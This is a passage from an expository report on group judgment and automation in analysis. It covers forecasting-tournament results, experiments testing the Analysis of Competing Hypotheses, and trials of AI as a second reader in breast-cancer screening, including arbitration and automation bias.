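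The two kinds of dissent can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied people's tendency to persist with a losing course of action. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Some groups began with mixed opinions, and some had a member who acted as devil's advocate. The tendency to persist was weaker in groups that had both. Perhaps the formal role made it easier for people who already had doubts to express them. If so, a devil's advocate would be less useful in an agency that had replaced most of its analysts.

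### Forecasting alone and in teams

Most of these groups worked briefly on invented problems, but the Good Judgment Project followed people who forecast real events over many months. It was one of five university groups in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American agency that funds intelligence research. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years, from 2011 to 2013. Volunteers gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update them until each question closed.

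In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to one of several conditions. Some worked alone, and others worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. A third group worked in online teams of up to 25, whose members could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise each other's. In the second year, they dropped the condition in which people saw only the spread of forecasts.

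The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. The table gives average scores for volunteers who had no training in probability, at two stages in the life of a question.

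| How volunteers worked | Year 1, middle two weeks | Year 1, last week | Year 2, middle two weeks | Year 2, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.39 | 0.30 | – | – |
| In teams | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Team members' scores were about 18% better in the middle of a question and 29% to 38% better near the end. Seeing other people's numbers helped only slightly in this comparison, so most of the gain seems to have come from sharing information and reasons. But the gain can't all be due to conversation, because teams also had instruction in giving constructive criticism and keeping high standards of evidence. Team members who commented more were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), but keen forecasters may put more effort into both commenting and forecasting.

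In the second year, the project put its 60 best performers into five elite teams. They scored 0.19 in the middle two weeks and 0.07 in the last week. Mellers and colleagues think that working together sharpened their skill, but the members were also unusually able and diligent. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams.

An agency could instead keep its forecasters apart and combine their answers with a formula. The project's best formula gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and pushed the combined probability away from 50%. The last step helps when forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Their average is 70%, but anyone who had both pieces of evidence should say 84%. Moving the average further from 50% partly corrects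 for the fact that they didn't share their evidence.

The same adjustment backfires in a hidden profile. If three people each put 60% on the wrong candidate because they have seen the same misleading facts, treating their opinions as independent raises that candidate's probability to 77%. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows that weighting votes by confidence can fail in the same way, because it also assumes opinions are independent.

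The project beat the simple average of the crowd, and Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit a mixture of training, teams, prediction markets, elite teams and better formulas in *Forecasting Tournaments*. Mellers and colleagues also conclude that psychological and statistical methods worked best together. But they compared the average scores of individuals inside and outside teams, which doesn't show that discussion beats pooling. A direct test would compare a team's combined forecast with the combined forecast of the same number of people working separately.

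### How discussion can make errors more alike

Discussion can improve every analyst's judgment and still make their average worse. The five analysts in the earlier example are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and their errors correlate at 0.2, so their average is typically wrong by 6.0 points. If discussion reduces each analyst's typical error to 8.5 points but raises the correlation to 0.6, their average is typically wrong by 7.0 points. At that correlation, each analyst's error would have to fall to about 7.3 points for the average to be as accurate as it was before the discussion.

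The tournament scores don't show how much more alike the team members' errors became. Teams did badly on at least one question, which asked whether a confrontation with government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill someone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44, which was worse than the 1.31 for untrained people working alone. Those scores are roughly what estimates of 15% and 19% would have earned. Both estimates may have been reasonable, and a single surprise is weak evidence against teams.

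Experiments provide more direct evidence of harm. Kerschreiter and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which discussion made like-minded groups search more one-sidedly than their members' separate choices would have predicted, and made groups with mixed opinions search less one-sidedly.

*The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found a similar pattern in an exercise modelled on intelligence analysis. Bias was much lower among people working alone or in groups with mixed views than in like-minded groups, which suggests that working with like-minded people increased bias.

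Klocke cites an experiment in which just being told their colleagues' preferences led people to make worse decisions in a hidden profile. Yet forecasters in the tournament did slightly better when they could see other people's forecasts, probably because a stranger's forecast of a real event may reflect news that the reader has missed. In a hidden profile, everyone's first preference comes largely from the same misleading facts, so hearing it repeated makes people more confident without giving them new evidence.

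People also keep their doubts to themselves. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* reviews classic experiments in which people sometimes publicly agreed with a majority that was wrong, but did so much less when even one other person disagreed with the majority. It also cites research on real jurors, some of whom voted with the majority while privately preferring a different verdict. A team's unanimous assessment can therefore hide disagreements that separate written judgments would have recorded.

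### Students, managers and volunteers as stand-ins for analysts

The students who chose a pilot had an easier job than analysts in several ways. All their facts were true and about equally important, and the experimenters had told them that a right answer existed and that their colleagues knew things they didn't. Analysts have to judge unreliable sources and may not realise that a colleague holds a relevant report. But analysts can usually consult their files and take days over a question, while the students had to work from memory.

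Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found one-sided search in working adults, so it is not limited to students. Management researchers have also tested these techniques on people with real responsibilities. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), for example, studied fast-rising middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*. Professional involvement may make the bias worse. The naval trainees, who were deciding a question about their own profession, searched more one-sidedly than the school students. However, the two groups had different questions, so their occupation may not be the reason.

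The tournament volunteers did work much closer to that of analysts. All had a degree, and almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a later study of 743 of the participants with nearly the same title as Heuer's handbook, reports that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. But they received regular scores, which analysts seldom do. They also answered precise questions that somebody else had chosen, whereas in 2022 nobody asked Israeli analysts to estimate the chance that Hamas would carry out the plan Israel had captured.

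Tests on working analysts are harder to find. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted that IARPA evaluates promising new methods but does not support research on intelligence agencies' current practices.

Analysts probably pool facts in much the same way as other groups, but they may benefit less from dissent, mainly because of rank. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues required a unanimous decision, so two students could not outvote the third and had to deal with the objection. The sergeant in Unit 8200 had no such veto, so her superiors could end the argument by ignoring her emails.

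## Tests of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

An analyst can also argue against her own conclusion without a colleague who disagrees or a superior who will listen. Structured analytic techniques are written procedures for doing this, meant to make analysts' reasoning explicit and open to challenge. American and British agencies promoted them after the Iraq failure. One of the best known is the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which rates how well each item of evidence fits several explanations and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

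An agency might need fewer dissenters if Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) worked well enough, but experiments have found no reliable gain in accuracy from it, and in some it made people's probability estimates less coherent. Averaging several analysts' separate judgments helped more. In most of the tests, people worked alone on a short puzzle, so the results don't settle whether ACH helps a team argue about a real problem.

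### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer developed ACH at the CIA for particularly difficult questions. He thought that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right, look for evidence that supports it and stop when they find some. Much of that evidence would fit other answers equally well, just as a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but not which illness it is. His procedure has eight steps:

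1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from analysts who have different perspectives.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that should have happened but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and delete evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
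5. Draw tentative conclusions by trying to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the favourite.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

### A matrix with three hypotheses

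The employee whose account was used to copy four thousand files in one night may have been backing up an old laptop or stealing the files, or an intruder may have been using her account. The table lists invented evidence for this case. A plus means an item is consistent with the explanation, a minus means it is inconsistent, and a zero means it has no bearing. The percentages show how likely each item would be if the explanation were true.

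| Evidence | Backup | Theft | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| An anomaly detector raised an alert about the copying | + (90%) | + (90%) | + (90%) |
| The company had ordered her a new laptop | + (90%) | 0 (10%) | 0 (10%) |
| The copying took place after midnight | − (20%) | + (60%) | + (60%) |
| The files went to a personal USB drive | − (20%) | + (80%) | − (20%) |
| The login used her fingerprint | + (90%) | + (90%) | − (10%) |
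| **Number of minuses** | **2** | **0** | **2** |

ACH ranks theft first and leaves the other two hypotheses tied. The anomaly alert doesn't affect this ranking, because copying on that scale would trigger the detector whatever the reason for it. An analyst following step 4 would therefore delete the alert from the evidence, even though it started the inquiry.

Applying Bayes' theorem to the same evidence gives a different answer. Each explanation's starting probability is multiplied by the probability of each item of evidence under that explanation, and the three results are then scaled to add up to 100%. This assumes that the items are independent of one another under each explanation. Suppose past investigations of similar alerts found a backup 90% of the time, theft 8% and an intruder 2%.

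| Calculation | Backup | Theft | Intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal starting chances, leaving out the laptop order | 7.5% | 90% | 2.5% |
| Equal starting chances, all five items | 42% | 56% | 2% |
| Starting chances from past investigations, all five items | 89% | 11% | Under 0.1% |

The top row is close to what ACH does, and it also makes theft clearly the most likely explanation. The laptop order raises the chance of a backup from 7.5% to 42%, but ACH gives the order no weight because it supports one explanation without contradicting the others. The past investigations raise the chance to 89%, and ACH has no step for including them. The company should still ask about the USB drive, since an 11% chance of theft is serious, but it shouldn't begin by treating her as a thief.

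Heuer ignored supporting evidence because analysts can find a long list of it for almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas one contradiction may be enough to reject a hypothesis. That works for a claim like "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Intelligence evidence is rarely that decisive. For example, making a backup after midnight is unusual, but it doesn't rule out an innocent explanation.

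He did allow for some of these problems. He called the count of minuses only a rough ranking and suggested analysts could replace the pluses and minuses with probabilities like those in the table. He also wrote, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." An analyst could add the past investigations as a sixth item and mark it as inconsistent with theft, but theft would then have one minus and still come first.

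The scores also depend on how readily an analyst uses the stronger marks, so analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions. Later versions of ACH score an inconsistent item −1 and a highly inconsistent one −2. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against explanation A, and that three items count more heavily against explanation B. All three give A a total of −5. The first marks every item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and so favours A. The second uses −2 twice and −1 once, for a total of −5, and gets a tie. The third uses −1 throughout, for a total of −3, and favours B.

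### Fifty British analysts

In the most direct test, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, received a half-day of ACH training and had to use the technique. The others could work however they liked and were trained afterwards.

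Each analyst had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts also had twelve facts about the man, such as his languages and whether he had a job, and knew what percentage of each tribe fitted each one. They could assume everything he said was true. If the facts are treated as independent, Bayes' theorem gives the tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so the third was the best answer.

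| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered which evidence was most useful for telling the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
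| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The totals differ because some analysts without ACH didn't write enough for Dhami and colleagues to classify their work. Neither group did much better than guessing, which would have been right a quarter of the time.

In a questionnaire, the analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The results came out in 2018. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. The typical error for each tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that ACH failed to help than that it did harm.

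ACH did make analysts much better at rating how useful each fact was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 without ACH. But ACH users who rated the facts well were hardly more accurate about the tribes than those who rated them badly, while in the group without ACH, better ratings went with greater accuracy. One possible reason is that ACH makes analysts look carefully at each item but then combines the items with a crude rule. Nobody had predicted this result, so it needs repeating.

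Most of the analysts didn't follow ACH as taught, so a defender could object that the experiment didn't test the method itself. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, as their training required, while 19 counted evidence on both sides. Only one scored the evidence consistently from item to item. Dhami and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH despite repeated instructions. Even the British defence ministry's handbook departs from Heuer by telling analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after ordinary training. It can't show what would happen if they followed every step, but analysts at an agency that teaches ACH will mostly use it as those in the experiment did.

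The comparison group wasn't working purely by intuition either. Sixteen of its 25 members drew a matrix of their own.

### Recalibrating and averaging the answers

The researchers then tried to improve the answers the analysts had given. They first changed each analyst's four probabilities as little as possible to make them add up to 100%. For example, answers of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so each would fall by 5 points. This adjustment cut the typical error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging everyone's adjusted answers cut it to 9.

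Recalibration worked because totals that were too high accounted for much of the error, about 73% with ACH and 50% without it. Once the totals were corrected, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Averaging then cancelled some of the errors that analysts didn't share, as the formula for correlated errors predicts. Combining as few as three analysts gave most of the benefit. Giving extra weight to analysts whose original answers were more coherent didn't help.

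These gains are less impressive when compared with some very simple answers. An analyst who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had a typical error of 13.5 points, lower than the average analyst's error even after recalibration. Using the tribes' shares of the population as the answer would have given an error of 9.5 points, about the same as the average of all 50 analysts' answers. ACH has no step for using population shares, and only three of the analysts who applied ACH used them.

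Averaging random numbers also reduced the error, because averaging pulls every answer towards 25%, and 25% was never very far wrong in this puzzle. But averaging the analysts' answers, unlike averaging random numbers, also improved their ranking of the tribes. The analysts had some insight as a group, although most showed little individually.

ACH may even make pooling less effective. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe another experiment in which people playing analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. The pooled answers were more accurate before ACH than after, and the gap widened as more people's answers were pooled. This would happen if ACH led people to make the same error. The participants also tended to count two pieces of evidence as independent when one always accompanied the other, which resembles the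 mistake of treating repeated reports about Iraq's mobile laboratories as confirmation.

Some evidence from inside the agencies suggests that pooling works on real questions. American intelligence ran a classified prediction market whose forecasts were substantially more accurate than conventional analysis of the same questions. But analysts could see the combined forecast as they made their own, so their judgments weren't independent, and the market tested pooling and information sharing together.

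### Tests with other people and other puzzles

The tribe puzzle was unusual in having exact percentages and no doubtful sources, so Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to decide, in six invented cases, whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check, with one answer labelled "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants with official reliability grades.

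The participants first gave a probability for each of these words and grades, which let Karvetski and Mandel apply Bayes' theorem to each person's numbers. In one case, the background check and a doubtful informant suggested that the suspect was a street artist, while a completely reliable informant said he was in a gang. Someone who rated these sources at 75%, 55% and 95% should have put the chance of gang membership at 84%. ACH also favoured gang membership in the sample matrix for this case, so it doesn't always mislead people.

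But ACH didn't make people's answers more coherent. The six cases were three pairs, with the evidence for the two explanations swapped within each pair, so the answers should have swapped too. They were off by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a borderline statistically significant difference. Both groups were too cautious. Their adjusted probabilities were on average only 13 points from 50%, when their own ratings of the evidence justified 33. ACH users gave evidence they had rated no better than a coin toss about a third as much weight as perfect evidence. The suspects were invented, so the experiment measured whether people's answers were consistent, not whether they were correct.

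ACH is meant mainly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a view one already prefers. Karvetski and Mandel cite a 2019 experiment in which ACH reduced neither this bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. The experiment used the version of ACH taught to British intelligence staff and a case based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Because the groups were small, it had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit.

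An earlier test was more encouraging, but its results are even less certain because it had only 24 participants across four conditions. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) found that ACH reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of intelligence work, but not among those with experience, who showed less bias to begin with.

In a test with 191 law students, those assigned to use ACH and those who only read about bias both asked more questions that might clear a suspect than questions that might incriminate him. ACH did not change how guilty they thought he was, and only about a third of the students assigned to it reported using the matrix.

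Researchers later tested the layout of the matrix by giving 161 students and staff at a British university the same evidence in different formats. People were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone when the hypotheses ran down the side and the evidence across the top, the reverse of Heuer's matrix. His layout showed no advantage over plain text. This suggests that even the layout was a guess, though it isn't evidence about the technique's other steps.

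The researchers then tested 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets without asking them to use ACH. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence and 15% relied on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Almost everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did, but that group had just nine people.

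These results suggest that analysts don't always need ACH to consider contrary evidence. But none of the participants had believed one of the hypotheses for years, briefed a prime minister on it or built a career around it. The Israeli analysts of 1973 and the CIA's weapons analysts had much more reason to defend their views, so the tests probably understate the bias that ACH would have to overcome in an agency.

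A review of the published research found six experiments on ACH and concluded that the technique as a whole had little or no benefit. Mandel, who worked on the studies of the British analysts and the Canadian graduates, was involved in three of the six, so the results are not fully independent. Other researchers also found no clear benefit, however.

### The case for keeping ACH

Heuer thought ACH would improve the odds of reaching the right answer, though he never promised that it would. He also thought it would leave an audit trail, so that people who disagreed could find exactly where they differed. If analysts had compared matrices on Iraq's aluminium tubes in 2002, for example, they would have found that they differed over whether the tubes' exact match to a rocket's dimensions counted against the centrifuge explanation, and they could then have argued about that cell of the matrix.

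The experiments hardly tested this benefit, because most used people working alone. The CACHE study did use teams, but as Dhami and colleagues point out, all of them used a group version of ACH, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without it. ACH did not remove the bias in the study's like-minded teams.

The audit trail may be unreliable, however. Nine of the 25 British analysts who used ACH reached conclusions that didn't match their own revised matrices. A reviewer who checked those matrices would have checked reasoning that didn't lead to the conclusion. The analysts without ACH left fewer complete records, but every conclusion the researchers could check followed from the analyst's working.

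The tests also gave people nearly all the hypotheses in advance. In real failures, often nobody has listed the correct hypothesis, such as Sadat's limited war or Saddam having destroyed his weapons. Heuer cites India's nuclear tests in 1998, which American intelligence failed to predict because it saw no sign of preparations. He argues that ACH would have made analysts consider whether India was hiding them. This is plausible, but it is easy to list the right hypothesis after the event. There is little research on whether ACH helps people think of hypotheses. In the work that Dhami and colleagues summarise, 27 junior engineers didn't consistently think of more hypotheses with ACH than with two other techniques.

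The best evidence that structured techniques widen analysis comes from actual intelligence reports. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, examined a small sample of reports from the CIA, the DIA and the National Intelligence Council. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications than the rest. However, the reasoning behind the techniques wasn't always clear to the reader, which weakens the claim that they make analysis easier to check.

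The study compared existing reports and was not an experiment. Analysts may have used the techniques mostly for open-ended questions, or when they had more time, and either could explain the wider range. The finding also covers structured techniques in general, so it can't show what ACH contributed.

Listing more outcomes doesn't by itself make a report more accurate. Suppose one report gives five outcomes a 20% chance each, and a second gives one of them 70% and another 30%. If the 70% outcome happens, the Brier scores are 0.80 for the broad report and 0.18 for the narrow one, where lower is better. If an outcome that only the broad report listed happens instead, the scores are 0.80 and 1.58. With these numbers, the broad report has the better average score only if the narrow one omits the actual outcome fairly often.

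Listing more possibilities can also distort the probabilities analysts assign to them. The British analysts estimated how likely the captured man was to come from either hostile tribe, and how likely he was to come from each one. The separate probabilities added up to more than the combined one, and the same happened with the friendly tribes. A report with many detailed scenarios may therefore make all of them seem too likely. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments in which writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Supporters reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for different futures, not to predict which one will happen. That is a good reason to value breadth, but testing it requires measuring how well scenarios prepare policymakers rather than how accurate predictions are.

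Neither RAND's small sample nor the agencies' own reviews can settle the matter. The agencies regularly grade a sample of their reports for quality, but Artner and colleagues found that they neither check whether the judgments were accurate nor systematically record which techniques their analysts used. Two older experiments at American military intelligence centres, which Artner and colleagues describe, did measure accuracy. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved it in one and had little effect in the other.

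### What a pipeline would lose

Dropping ACH from an analytic pipeline probably wouldn't reduce accuracy much. Analysts might lose some useful habits, though, since the British analysts who used it were better at judging which evidence mattered and far more likely to test their assumptions. An agency could keep those habits without tallying inconsistent evidence by asking analysts to list rival explanations, estimate how likely each item of evidence would be under each one, and include the base rate. Dhami and colleagues also recommend asking people how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way, which has reduced bias in other experiments.

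No known test from 2025 or 2026 has measured whether conclusions become more accurate when a language model carries out ACH or helps analysts with it. Software could add up the scores correctly and apply the same scale to every item, which few analysts managed. But it would still ignore supporting evidence and base rates if it followed Heuer's rule.

Dropping separate human judgments would do more harm, because averaging them removed much of the error in the British experiment. A single assessment, whether written by a person or a model, leaves nothing to average. It also hides disagreements that might be worth investigating. If four analysts put the chance of theft at 10% and a fifth puts it at 70%, their manager has a reason to ask the fifth what she noticed. A matrix with a column for theft shows that somebody considered theft, but not that one analyst thought it much more likely than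 the others did.

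## Breast screening: replacing one of two human readers with AI

Many breast-screening programmes have two people read every scan, and researchers have tested having AI do some of the second reader's work. They can later check the readings against biopsies and cancers that appear before the next screening. This makes screening the closest thing to a controlled test of replacing a human judge with software.

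Cancer detection did not fall in these trials, and in the largest it rose by 29%. But radiologists still made the final decisions and reviewed disputed cases. In experiments where radiologists saw the AI's answer before settling on their own, many followed it when it was wrong.

### Double reading

In double reading, two trained readers each examine a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a modest gain for a programme that finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, and it takes twice as many readings at a time when many countries are short of radiologists.

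The two readers are not always independent. In Britain, the second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader knows the first's decision, while at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, neither reader sees the other's.

Programmes also differ in how they settle disagreements. Some British centres send only disputed cases to arbitration, and others arbitrate every proposed recall. Swedish centres hold a consensus meeting, in which two radiologists look at the images again and decide together.

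Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. They are the best available count of missed cases, although not all result from mistakes. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which about 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Others may have been invisible or not yet there.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place at four sites in Skåne in 2021 and 2022. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either ordinary double reading or screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more.

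The table combines screening results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with two-year follow-up results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | With AI | Double reading without AI |
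|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

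With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, and there was almost no increase in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to rule out a rise of more than 20%, and did. Some coverage, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presented the 12% as an established reduction.

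The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but only about 11 fewer appeared in the next two years (about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, based on the rates in the table). Many of the other 65 or so would probably have been found later, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is reassuring. But the number of interval cancers is the better measure of errors that nobody caught, and it was not clearly lower with AI.

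### Where the second reader's time went

MASAI still let human readers disagree, but it concentrated second opinions on the scans most likely to show cancer. Lång and colleagues broke down the results for roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI risk score | Scans | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
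| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The second radiologist read only 7% of the scans, but those scans contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Over the whole trial, about the same share of cases went to a consensus meeting with AI (3.8%) as without it (3.7%).

A person still looked at every scan, including the 30,464 with the lowest AI scores, whereas a typical security filter removes some cases from human view. Radiologists also often overruled the software. They were told to recall the riskiest 1% of scans unless the alarm was obviously false, but they recalled only 39% of them.

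The AI seems to have made different errors from the radiologists, which helps to explain the result. In earlier studies of the same software, about 45% of interval cancers had received the AI's top score at the previous screening, when human readers passed the scans as normal. Only about 10% of all scans get that score.

MASAI gave radiologists risk scores and marks as well as changing the division of labour, so it can't show how much each part contributed or that dropping the second reader is harmless by itself. The trial also used only one AI product and one group of mostly experienced radiologists. The second reader in Skåne sees the first reader's verdict, so the trial compared the AI with a weaker form of double reading than two independent judgments.

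### AI as an independent reader

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at the Stockholm hospital, tested a more direct substitution. For each of 55,581 women, two radiologists and an AI system judged the mammogram without seeing one another's answers. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists who could see the AI's findings discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares different combinations of readers on the same women.

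| Who read the scans first | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

When AI replaced the second radiologist, screening missed 8 cancers that only that radiologist had flagged and found 19 that only the AI had flagged, a net gain of 11. The AI did better as a second reader partly because it made different mistakes from the first reader. It also flagged many more healthy women, but the consensus discussion removed so many of these false alarms that recalls fell by 4%.

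AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half the recalls. This is weaker evidence for removing people than it looks, because two radiologists still discussed every scan the AI flagged, and they knew whether their colleagues had flagged it too. If a hospital used only AI for the first reading, the radiologists discussing a scan wouldn't have that information.

Detection was also higher with AI in two studies from other programmes, by 17% and 18%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain some of the increase.

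AI can also be an extra reader. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study called GEMINI, software picked out 1,345 scans for an extra human review. Reviewers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers, or one for every 122 extra reviews. About 90% of these reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading.

### What arbitrators do with AI flags

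An extra cancer flag helps only if the people who settle the disagreement act on it. In ScreenTrustCAD, they recalled 14.2% of women whom just one radiologist had flagged but 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Among the recalled women, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged only by the AI. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports these figures from a follow-up analysis.

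The panels seem to have demanded stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. They may have distrusted the software, but they also knew that two colleagues had found nothing suspicious. The researchers offer another explanation, that the AI may respond to signs less obvious to a radiologist. Only follow-up of the women who were not recalled can show how many cancers the panels dismissed.

A British study with such follow-up, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres. It replaced the original second reader's decision with that of a Google AI system, then had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate the cases as they would in practice. The records covered 39 months after each scan, so they included interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening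 round.

After arbitration, the human–AI pairing performed about as well as two human readers. It caught 49.2% of all these cancers, compared with 48.0% for two humans, and correctly cleared slightly more healthy women. Human readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations rose by 53%, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that reading time still fell by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as one reading.

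Arbitration removed much of the AI's potential advantage. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32% of the women who later developed interval cancers, about twice the share flagged by two human readers. After arbitration, the shares were 9% with AI and 6% without. Arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI flags, including 28 for interval cancers and 52 for cancers found at the next screening round.

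Some of the 93 decisions were reasonable. Experts had marked the true location of the cancer in 84 of the cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw nothing at the spot the AI had marked had good grounds for rejecting the flag, even though the woman had cancer. Arbitrators also often had older mammograms, which can expose a false alarm but may also make a slow-growing cancer look harmless.

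### When radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

Radiologists can ignore a correct AI flag, but they can also accept the software's answer without enough checking, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

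| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

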